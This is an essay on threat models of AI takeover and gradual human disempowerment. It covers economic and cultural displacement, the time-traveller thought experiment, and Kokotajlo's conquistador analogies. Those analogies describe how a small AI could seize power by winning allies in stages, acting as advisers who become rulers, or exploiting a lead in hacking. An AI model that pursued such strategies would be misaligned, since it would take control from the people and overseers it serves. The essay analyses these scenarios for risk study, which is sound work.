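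People influence the economy mostly through their wages. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does a job better and more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that switch to AI. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so even firms that would prefer to hire people find fewer qualified candidates. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

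Human shareholders might still own all of this, in which case influence would pass to a small group of people rather than to AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect even the shareholders for long, because AI would make too many decisions too quickly for them to oversee. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs, however, were people who had ambitions and could own property. AI would need something similar, or owners who carelessly stopped checking what it did with their money.

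Ideas and customs spread through people, so one that ruins the community that holds it tends to die out. AI could weaken this safeguard because it can now write, recommend and pass on ideas, and could keep an idea going however badly it affected people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the episode is only weak evidence of what a culture spread by AI might be like.

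The argument about the state draws on countries that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers need little tax from citizens and tend to listen to them less. By contrast, the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed an educated workforce, and both countries later became democracies. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be more like the oil states. If AI did the work of police and soldiers, it could detect unrest early, and there would be no human officers or soldiers to refuse orders to suppress it. Politicians would also ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments preoccupied with visible crises may lose the experts who could have challenged the AI's advice. Norway is an important exception to the oil comparison, because it was a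 democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive a change in the source of government revenue, at least while people still run them.

If the economy failed people, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and they would lose the leverage they have as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture, where a government that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what they read about the government. Meanwhile, companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and the public, as tobacco firms did for decades. People who lose their jobs to AI could therefore also have less say in elections and public debate.

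This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked, which makes it hard to know when to object. The argument depends on AI replacing people across nearly all kinds of work. If people were still needed for even a modest share of that work, and could organise, they might keep a good deal of leverage.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow process, but hers ends in collapse. She contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a single event such as an AI takeover destroys humanity's prospects, with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through networked appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated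 nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. This collapse need not leave anyone in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that could keep running smoothly without serving people.

Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms. That afternoon, the algorithms reacted to one large sale and to each other, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value. Prices recovered within half an hour. The crash is good evidence that slow adoption can lead to sudden failure, but the recovery counts against the most demanding part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, that society would be unable to recover.

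### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that makes them better. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise.

People's beliefs about AI can matter more than what it has done. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues, if the public blames AI for a round of layoffs, it may not matter much whether AI caused them. Shared grievances can turn into movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and won some rules on its use. Many of the workers now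 at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs, one of people whose income depends on AI and another of people it has displaced.

Personal relationships could add to the same conflict, as some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others come to resent a system that watches them and tells them what to do. Countries are also likely to respond differently, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore finds it implausible that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

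Upheaval could even come before the technology that people fear. Jedlička distinguishes the *technological singularity*, a hypothetical threshold at which AI progress transforms the world, from a *social singularity*, in which people's reactions to the expected threshold become powerful enough to change the course of AI. Predictions of superhuman AI might then provoke a movement that prevents it from being built. The idea is plausible, but Jedlička doesn't say how large a reaction would have to be to count as a social singularity, and he accepts that the framework is not a predictive model. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

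Kulveit and colleagues had already given the best reply, which is that companies and countries that hold back on AI lose ground to those that don't. They discuss resistance, including limits on AI's autonomy and taxes on its profits, but expect most such measures to be stopgaps. A company has a motive to evade any rule that costs it money. A country that restrains AI may preserve its citizens' influence at home while wealth and military power move to countries that don't. The example of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers, supports this reply more than it supports Jedlička's argument, since he says their direct impact didn't last.

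The strength of the reply depends on how much a country gains from delegating more to AI. Take two economies of the same size, one of which restrains AI and grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 3%, it will be about 10% larger after ten years, which voters in the first country might well accept. If it grows by 10%, it will be more than twice as large, and the first country's generals will be alarmed. Strikes, sabotage and riots would also reduce the gains from delegating to AI. A rule that binds every firm in a market puts none of them at a disadvantage at home, so the main difficulty is foreign competition. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist losing power, but does less to show that they would succeed against competitors who were growing much faster.

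### Observations that would favour each theory

These arguments predict different results when a president orders the government's AI systems to change course. If the systems obey at once and nobody else has to agree, the situation is the one Forethought fears. If the president, like the finance minister in year six, has the authority to change course but no workable way to do it, that supports Kulveit and colleagues. If courts, unions or voters force the change after a long fight, Jedlička has the better account.

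Signs that a coup was becoming easier would appear first in procurement contracts and inside AI companies. They would include an army that depends on one AI supplier, a leader who asks for weaker legal checks on government systems, and executives who use far more capable models than their staff or auditors have access to. The theory would look weaker if armies automated but kept several suppliers and required several people to approve major orders.

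Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking gradual disempowerment through labour's share of the economy, AI's share as a separate category, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A falling labour share would not be enough evidence on its own, because it could just mean that a few owners were getting richer. Comparing governments would provide stronger evidence. If governments that relied on AI profits for revenue began to neglect schools or restrict voting, while similar governments that still taxed wages did not, the difference would be hard to explain without something like this theory.

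Jedlička's view would gain support if restrictions on AI lasted even as less restrictive countries pulled ahead, or if countries with the same technology ended up with very different distributions of power. Large protests would be inconclusive if companies kept adopting AI just as fast. The clearest sign of a social singularity would be a political crisis over AI at a time when AI had changed few people's lives.

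More than one of these theories could be right, and resistance might even help a coup. Forethought expects leaders to face less scrutiny in an emergency, and widespread riots over lost jobs would give a head of state a reason to deploy AI police quickly and with few legal checks. If AI had already taken over most of the work, the rioters would also gain little by going on strike.

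## The thought experiment of a modern person sent back in time

The arguments so far mostly concern AI that companies and governments already use. Imagining a person with plenty of knowledge but no social position helps show what knowledge can achieve by itself. In 2020, Katja Grace asked whether a person from that year, sent back to about 1200, could gain more social power than they had in their own time. People she knew were discussing the much stronger claim that some travellers would have a real chance of taking over the world, which Grace found implausible.

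Mark Twain told a version of the story in his novel *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889). Hank Morgan, a superintendent in an American arms factory, wakes up in sixth-century England after a blow to the head. He escapes execution by predicting an eclipse, becomes the king's chief minister, and builds schools, factories and a telegraph. Then the Church turns the country against him. Twain made things easy for Hank by having him know far more than most people would, including how to build almost any machine and the date of the eclipse.

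### What one person knows about a bicycle

The first obstacle Grace describes is that hardly anyone knows how to make the things they use. Modern societies manage because different specialists hold different parts of the knowledge, but a traveller takes only one person's share. She chose the bicycle as her example because it is simple and most of its machinery is visible.

Even so, people remember how a bicycle is put together badly. Lawson, in *The science of cycology*, asked 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch. Of these, 44% made at least one mistake that would have severely impaired the bicycle. Many ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing was not the main reason, since 40% also picked a wrong picture from a set of four. Among 68 cycling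 enthusiasts, only 9% made a mistake in the drawing.

One reader of Grace's essay objected that a few minutes is too short for a fair test. He was very confident that in a day or two he could work out a bicycle from the scattered facts he already knew. A second reader bet him $500 at even odds that he couldn't. The first reader could work with a friend, but he couldn't look at a bicycle, search the internet or ask an expert. The bettors had trouble agreeing on what would count as success. One idea was to have somebody who knew bicycles list the important features in advance. Another was to ask whether a person building from the drawing would end up with a decent bicycle, forgiving any mistake that would become obvious during assembly. The first reader and a friend filmed themselves working and produced several drawings that the first reader felt good about. But the videos didn't make clear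 whether the two had understood enough, so the bettors annulled the bet.

A clear win would have shown only that a person can recover a design by thinking about it. The second reader said he would be most surprised if someone built a reasonable bicycle within a month from hardware-store materials, but the first reader didn't want to spend a month trying.

### The tools that make the tools

Grace's second obstacle would remain even for an expert who builds bicycles at home. She guesses that, with help from local craftsmen, the expert could demonstrate a bicycle in 1200 using wood, cast iron and leather, but perhaps not one worth paying for. The expert knows how to assemble modern parts, but doesn't have the machines that make them or know how those machines work. Other readers added that a useful bicycle needs ball bearings, rubber tyres and good roads, and that anybody rich enough to buy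 one could already afford a horse. A microwave oven would be far harder to make because it depends on many more layers of earlier technology.

Sending all of modern society back might not be enough either. People in 1200 know how to make the tools of 1200 with the tools of 1200. Suppose they improve these tools over twenty years, then teach their children to make the tools of 1220 with the tools of 1220. The children have little reason to learn the older methods. After about forty steps, people have excellent tools and know how to make more of them, but perhaps nobody remembers how to reach them from the tools of 1200. If so, a culture keeps the best instructions for its present situation and discards many others, and much of its progress is stored in physical objects. Grace left open whether this really happens.

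In *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites describes something close to a test of the thought experiment. He bought a toaster for £3.94, found that it had 400 parts made of more than 100 materials, and gave himself about nine months to make one from scratch using only five materials. Modern metallurgy textbooks were useless to him because he had no smelting plant. An early treatise helped, and he copied the furnace in its woodcut, using a leaf blower instead of bellows. After a day and half a night of smelting, he still didn't have iron and had to finish with microwaves. The toaster worked for about five seconds before its heating element melted.

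The old treatise is evidence against the more pessimistic version of Grace's second obstacle, because a library had preserved a method that industry had dropped. A whole society sent back in time would also bring its historians and archaeologists. But having the instructions didn't make Thwaites a competent smelter, even though he worked in a country with electricity, railways and helpful professors.

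A society without its equipment would also be poor, so its engineers might have to spend their time farming. A Bessemer converter makes steel cheaply, but building one takes several tonnes of steel, which must first be made by a more expensive method. One reader guessed that a medieval society with modern education, open trade and no wars would still need three to ten generations to catch up. Another thought that the right knowledge could shorten each twenty-year step to one year, in which case forty steps would take about forty years.

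### A small lead over the neighbours

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that rebuilding modern technology would be slow, but replied that a conqueror wouldn't need to do it. The traveller would only need slightly better technology than local rivals, perhaps just for a few elite troops, and could take over one region and use its army to take the next. He mentioned as a precedent the spears and ships that the Spaniards had local people build in Mexico. He also argued that rediscovering something is much easier than discovering it, and said that knowing it is possible is 90% of the work.

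That figure seems too high for anything that depends on particular materials. Damascus steel, which Kokotajlo offered as an example of lost knowledge, may have disappeared because the mines whose ore contained the right impurities ran out. The smiths knew such steel was possible because they had made it, but their method stopped working.

Kokotajlo accepted that a lone traveller would have a much harder time than a few hundred armed men. Growing from one person to a hundred million takes eight tenfold increases, and a group of a hundred starts with two of them already made. This way of counting treats each increase as equally difficult. Another reader thought the gap between being alone and having two dozen companions was wider than that between two dozen and a million. If that is right, a small expedition's success is weak evidence about one person's prospects.

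Conquered regions would be hard to rule because distant governors would misunderstand or ignore orders. Kokotajlo answered that European kings had the same problem with their colonies, and that it did little to help the people they had conquered. He was more cautious about applying this history to AI, and wrote in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that his cases were suggestive but proved nothing about it.

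### Why the traveller needs a patron

Grace had asked about social power, but most of her readers discussed metalworking. One reader complained about this, arguing that the traveller must first survive the first three days, then find out who holds power and why, and persuade some of those people to help. His half-joking plan was to learn the language beforehand, bring plastic jewels to trade, and find a friend willing to provide food and a bed outside town. The traveller's own germs would then start an epidemic, and the traveller would win a following by teaching people to wash their hands.

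A more promising plan is to find a *patron*, someone already in power who protects and equips the traveller. One reader first suggested Charlemagne, then settled on fourteenth-century Venice or seventeenth-century Japan. A strong ruler has money, workshops and soldiers, and can supply the political skill that a technically minded traveller may lack. To win the ruler's trust, the traveller would start with things that are easy to make and soon useful, such as simple codes, a mechanical telegraph or a cure for scurvy. Foreigners in history did find patrons by offering useful skills.

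The same reader warned that other rulers could copy the inventions. In 1700, Louis XIV or a ruler like him would hear of them and have craftsmen who could reproduce them. The reader therefore thought the task would be easier further back in time, when the gap in knowledge was wider. Kokotajlo thought it would be harder, because slower transport would make it hard to reach the rest of the world within a lifetime. They were answering slightly different questions, since the reader was concerned with keeping a lead and Kokotajlo with extending it.

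The patron can copy the inventions too. A traveller who wants the king's army to have gunpowder must teach somebody to make it, and then the king no longer needs the traveller. Keeping part of the recipe secret would preserve some leverage but would also make the king suspicious. A traveller without a steady supply of new ideas seems much more likely to be absorbed into the court than to displace the king. The traveller might still do very well, perhaps as a court mathematician, since mathematics needs few tools and even school algebra would impress people in 1200. The answer to Grace's original question would then be yes for many ordinary people, though none of them would gain control of a kingdom.

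Thought experiments are good at exposing hidden premises, such as which traveller we have in mind, how many companions they bring, and how long they have to gain power. A detailed story can also make a possibility easier to believe, as Twain's does for an adviser who rises through one well-timed prediction. But we can't use such stories to estimate how often travellers would succeed, because the author decides what the king does. Grace's readers knew much the same history and still disagreed about whether the task was nearly hopeless or fairly easy. The one attempt to settle a small part of the dispute by experiment ended without a result.

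### How an AI differs from the traveller

An AI trained on much of the written record can draw on far more knowledge than one person can remember, so the first obstacle is much weaker for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Most recent models he has tested get the bicycle's frame right, though Meta's Muse Wonder left out a bar. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 drew a correct frame and put the chain in the right place. An AI can also read both old and new metallurgy books.

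*BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) shows why knowing what something looks like, even well enough to draw it correctly, is a poor measure of the ability to engineer it. The paper scored bicycle designs on 10 objectives, such as low weight and low drag, and on 40 constraints, including whether the parts fit together and the frame is strong enough. Language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, did worse than methods that combined generative AI with an optimisation program. GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models can design today.

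The second obstacle would still exist for an AI, but in a different form. An AI would arrive in a world that already has factories, so it wouldn't have to rebuild modern industry with medieval tools. It would face Grace's problem only if it designed something that required machines nobody had built yet. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo treated physical embodiment and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres, though he expected a rapid economic transformation to overcome it. Software needs much less new equipment. A program that breaks into a computer runs on machines that already exist, so an AI's lead in knowledge could matter sooner in hacking than in manufacturing. By Willison's account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test.

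The traveller is the only person in 1200 with modern knowledge, whereas an AI has rivals from the start. In September 2026, OpenAI released two new models about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison records. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked second to Opus 5.5 on one widely used index, and promised to let anyone download it. The small lead over the neighbours that Kokotajlo describes is hard to keep when rivals are this close, unless a company has something much better that it hasn't released. People also already know about AI. Many trust it, so it doesn't have to win over a suspicious court, but governments have had time to think about what it might do.

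Running many copies would give an AI the companions that the lone traveller lacks. The copies could divide the work, and they would share a language and training, but probably blind spots too. They would need computing power, which somebody else would have to pay for.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* questions whether an AI should be compared to the traveller. It likens such models to markets and other ways people organise information, and contrasts them with people, who act on a changing world and think up new goals. If that is right, an AI is more like a library that the traveller carries, and the power goes to whoever uses it. This comparison fits today's agents less well than chatbots, because agents carry out plans of their own, though still mostly towards goals set by someone else.

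Finally, an AI runs on hardware that other people own. It has had a patron, the AI company, from the beginning, and that patron has more power over it than any king had over a foreign adviser. A medieval king could imprison a traveller, but an AI company can also copy its model, erase a month of the model's memory, or replay the same conversation to see whether the answer changes.

The patron also gains power over everyone who comes to rely on the AI. One fable in the spirit of Grace's question imagines an all-knowing scholar whom a king keeps under guard. A merchant follows the scholar's instructions and builds a city so far ahead of its time that nobody living there understands it. After the scholar dies, the city depends on his maintenance manuals, and over the generations the people who study them become priests. An AI wouldn't die of old age, but its owner could threaten to withdraw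 it or raise the price, and the people of such a city would have little choice but to pay.

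## Conquest by small forces: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The traveller in Katja Grace's thought experiment arrives alone and needs a patron. Early in the sixteenth century, Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each arrived in distant states with a few hundred companions and some unfamiliar weapons. Within a few years, Cortés had brought down the rulers of Mexico, Pizarro had done the same in Peru, and Albuquerque had seized some of the most valuable ports on the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests to argue that an AI might take over from a weak starting position. How well they support his argument depends on how they happened, because most of the people who fought on the winning side in the Americas weren't European.

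### How Tenochtitlan fell

According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an Aztec Empire of several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000 people, whom historians call the Mexica. On the way, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented the empire. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him for several months.

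This arrangement collapsed in 1520. Cortés had launched his expedition illegally, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. Holding the emperor had given Cortés control of the city only while people still obeyed the emperor.

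The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state long at odds with the Mexica, and the Tlaxcalans joined them in a new war. When the final siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. The city fell in August.

Because Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, the besiegers also needed ships. *Masters of the Land* (Fabian, 2024) describes how they got 13 brigantines, a type of small warship, onto the lake, which was far from the sea. Workers cut the timber in the forests of Tlaxcala. In February 1521, a caravan of about 30,000 indigenous people, guarded by 20,000 warriors, carried it more than 60 miles to Tetzcoco, near the lakeshore. Then 40,000 people spent about seven weeks digging a canal 12 feet wide, 12 feet deep and 9,100 feet long. These totals are rough. At an inquiry in 1565, one witness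 remembered more than 30,000 people in the caravan and another about 20,000. Two chroniclers put the number of diggers at 400,000, which modern historians tend to think is inflated.

Older histories credit the fleet to Cortés's genius or to his master shipwright, Martín López. Fabian argues that the indigenous workers were the true masters of the operation, since they supplied both labour and knowledge of the local forests and waters. That may go a little far, because the Spaniards contributed the design of the ships and the idea of using them. But the design was of little use without the allies. Cortés had already built three brigantines, which the Mexica destroyed, according to the American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*. He was able to build the later fleet in a friendly state.

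### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. The empire was much larger than the Aztec Empire, but an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. Atahualpa, who had just won the war against his brother, agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca. Pizarro ambushed him there, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. He then killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some of the Inca generals. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

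Spanish dominance wasn't complete until 1572, forty years after the ambush. The Spaniards installed a new emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and led a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The conquistadors also fought a civil war among themselves. During those years the Incas adopted some of the Spaniards' military advantages. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) cites examples from R. Alan Covey's history, in which Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

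In 1506, eight years after Portuguese ships first reached the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize its most important ports and shut other merchants out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, as well as local allies, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he never tried to overthrow the empires inland. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, so merchants could still bring goods to Europe through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed the plan by that year is too generous.

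### What Kokotajlo infers about AI

Kokotajlo offers the conquistadors as counterexamples to the assumption that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. He argues that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world quickly despite four disadvantages, and that an AI might overcome the same four.

One disadvantage was a lack of resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had and got little help from home. Because Cortés won largely through diplomacy, Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI takeover less as a war between humans and robots and more as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. By the time that group wins, the advisers might have become its real rulers. Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to claim that they represented a powerful state in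 order to get their first audiences.

The conquistadors also had only a modest advantage in technology. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Mexica and the Incas, but they didn't make the Spaniards invincible. Kokotajlo thinks the missing part of the explanation is skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. If skill made the difference, an AI might not need miraculous weapons, only an advantage in cunning or experience about as large as Cortés had over his opponents. But the warriors would also have been handicapped by belonging to a local people with enemies of its own, whereas Cortés was an outsider who could ally with almost anyone.

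Kokotajlo argues that an AI could start out ignorant and still be dangerous, because Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived and learned as he went. This point matters least of the four for current AI, which starts with far more information about human society than Cortés had about the Aztecs.

Finally, the conquerors were divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army, Pizarro fought other conquistadors, and Albuquerque took Malacca against a rival's orders. Rivalry between AI systems might therefore do little to protect people. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler turned the Spaniards against one another and prevailed, but he offers only a partial answer. One reason may be that ships kept bringing more Spaniards, while no ruler in Mexico could send an army to Spain.

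He draws the modest conclusion that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. This requires only that the cases happened roughly as he describes and that the features they share with the AI scenario are the ones that mattered.

### Winning allies in stages

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. People obey if they expect others to rally around this leader rather than a rival, and winning battles helps create that expectation. Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle, and defeated rivals can join too, so the conqueror can start with a small force and never has to face everybody at once.

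A simple illustration shows how quickly this could work. A force of 500 that doubles in size with each success reaches 128,000 after eight, but it has to win every time. With a 90% chance of success in each round, it wins all eight about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). With a 70% chance, it does so about 6% of the time. Moderately better odds in each round make the final result about seven times as likely, which supports the idea that a modest advantage can have enormous consequences. The calculation also shows that a force can be the favourite in every contest and still be very likely to fail overall.

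This calculation treats any defeat as final, but Cortés survived his flight from Tenochtitlan and recovered in Tlaxcala. If the force can lose once and carry on at its previous strength, its chance of completing the run rises from 43% to about 77%, or from 6% to about 20%. Having somewhere to recover after a defeat can help as much as having a better army.

In the discussion after the talk, one participant compared this process to becoming a billionaire. The richest people are able enough to stay in control of an enterprise while it grows to the size of the market, though they aren't a million times more able than the average person. Similarly, once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend mostly on how many people there are to conquer.

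Another participant wondered why nobody had conquered the whole world, if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that conquest usually benefits the conqueror, but that large empires struggle to communicate and to stay united once their enemies seem weak and far away. Someone else added that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongols ruled about 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. An AI wouldn't have to wait months for a letter from a distant governor, so slow communication may not limit it in the same way, but it would still have to keep its allies from changing sides.

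### Predictions made in advance

Kokotajlo had written his original argument after reading Wikipedia articles. He then began a 1,400-page history of both conquests, and before he had got far into it he published a set of predictions about what he would conclude. He later scored them himself. The main ones were:

| Prediction | Confidence | His own score |
|---|---|---|
| Disease deaths among Cortés's allies were within a factor of ten of those among his enemies | 80% | Yes |
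| Cortés would have had a better than 10% chance without the disease | 80% | Yes |
| Disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards | 60% | Between unclear and no |
| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | Horses came first, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added ships in last place but thought they arguably belonged higher |
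| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |
| Inca rulers made at least three serious mistakes that they would have avoided if they had known about Mexico | None given | Yes |

The unclear result on diplomatic cunning is the most interesting, because cunning was Kokotajlo's main addition to the usual explanation. He found that the Mexica had very good intelligence about Cortés from the beginning. They misjudged cannons, cavalry and fighting at night, but they learned from each defeat, even if they never fully mastered using pikes against horsemen. This suggests that they lacked experience rather than cunning. The evidence for a Spanish advantage in cunning is stronger in Peru, where the Incas let Pizarro through all their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and kept obeying an emperor he held prisoner.

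One reader praised the exercise but pointed out that the criteria were vague. A more serious problem is that several of the predictions were about what Kokotajlo himself would come to believe, and he then decided whether he believed it. What chance Cortés would have had without smallpox can't be determined from history books.

Kokotajlo's choice of book also weakened his evidence. William Prescott published his histories of the two conquests in 1843 and 1847, and Dyck describes how they shaped a tradition in which brave and resourceful Europeans are the main actors and indigenous people play secondary roles. Prescott's histories are therefore likely to make European cunning look like an important cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo later read other histories and still thought his original claims were correct, but again he was judging his own work. To his credit, he wrote down his expectations,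 which is the only reason readers can see where the evidence fell short of them.

### How much smallpox explains

Many people think disease explains the American conquests better than weapons or cunning do. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* gives a strong version of this view, claiming that smallpox reduced the population of Tenochtitlan by 40% in 1520 and that Cortés could not have taken the city without the epidemic.

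Historians disagree about how many people died. McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) recounts the controversy over an article by Francis Brooks, who concluded that the epidemic was "a mild attack of smallpox" with little further effect. Other estimates of the deaths in the city range from a fifth to a half of its people. Sources from the time also conflict. EBSCO's *Aztec Empire smallpox epidemic* notes that Cortés gave the disease little weight, whereas Aztec chronicles call 1520 the year of the pustules. Cortés had an obvious reason to play down the disease, since doing so gave him more credit for the conquest.

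After Matthew Barnett and others pressed him about disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this caveat after reading more, partly because smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. But according to *Smallpox Anecdotes in Motolinía, Gómara and Díaz*, a comparison of three early chroniclers, two of the three report that the disease killed many leaders, including Maxixcatzin of Tlaxcala, and that Cortés appointed leaders there in their place. An epidemic that killed equally on both sides could therefore still have increased his influence by letting him choose who led his allies.

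Kokotajlo also points out that Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived. That rule ended in an uprising, so it is weak evidence that Cortés could have kept the city. But his men provoked the uprising with a massacre, and he might have ruled longer if they hadn't.

The two sides also argued about what happens to a state that loses most of its people. Kokotajlo thought that even losing 90% of its people would reduce a state's strength only about tenfold, leaving the conquistadors still hopelessly outnumbered. His critics thought that a state would stop working long before that, because nobody would be left to pass on orders. Neither argument fits 1521 very well, because even high estimates put deaths in Tenochtitlan's first epidemic at around half the population. Much of the later loss came after the conquest. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* reports that outbreaks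 in 1520 and 1531 killed as many as 8 million people, and that further epidemics, possibly of a different disease, followed in 1545 and 1576. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576 may help explain why Spanish rule lasted, but they can't explain why Tenochtitlan fell.

According to the history Kokotajlo read, the epidemic in Peru mattered mainly because it killed potential soldiers and led to the civil war. Pizarro arrived just as the war was ending. Without that timing, he would have faced an emperor with a united army and no recent enemies among his own generals. The caveat about chaos therefore seems right for Peru and probably for Mexico, and Kokotajlo was too quick to drop it. His best reason for dropping it is that Albuquerque succeeded without help from an epidemic or a civil war.

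### Whose war it was

Many historians now think it is misguided to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, a question that Dyck says scholars asked for centuries. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* shows that black and indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that indigenous people saw the events as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. Figures such as 500 men for Cortés or 168 for Pizarro therefore include only part of the force that won.

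These allies had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Mexica and found the Spaniards useful for that. According to Library Journal's review, Stefan Rinke's *Conquistadors and Aztecs* shows Cortés working constantly to hold together his unruly Spanish troops and his alliances with indigenous peoples. Restall has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

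Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* complains that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths Restall attacks, and that few of his readers believed them. This criticism concerns the book's originality and doesn't weaken the case that the allies were important.

If the war was really between two indigenous coalitions, then 500 men didn't defeat an empire of millions. This weakens the popular story more than it weakens Kokotajlo's argument, because his model of conquest depends on winning allies. We still need to explain how the Spaniards came to rule the people who had helped them. Kokotajlo says that they broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. They took control gradually. At first they didn't speak the local languages, and they relied on local elites and the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Tlaxcala kept a favoured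 status and better treatment than its neighbours.

Tlaxcala first exploited the Spaniards as a weapon against its rivals, the Mexica, but the Spaniards eventually displaced it. In the summer of 1520, the Tlaxcalans could probably have killed the exhausted Spaniards or sent them away. Some years later they no longer could, although each step in between had served their interests against the Mexica. A political party or an army that uses AI to beat its rivals could end up in a similar position if it does not check along the way whether it could still do without the system.

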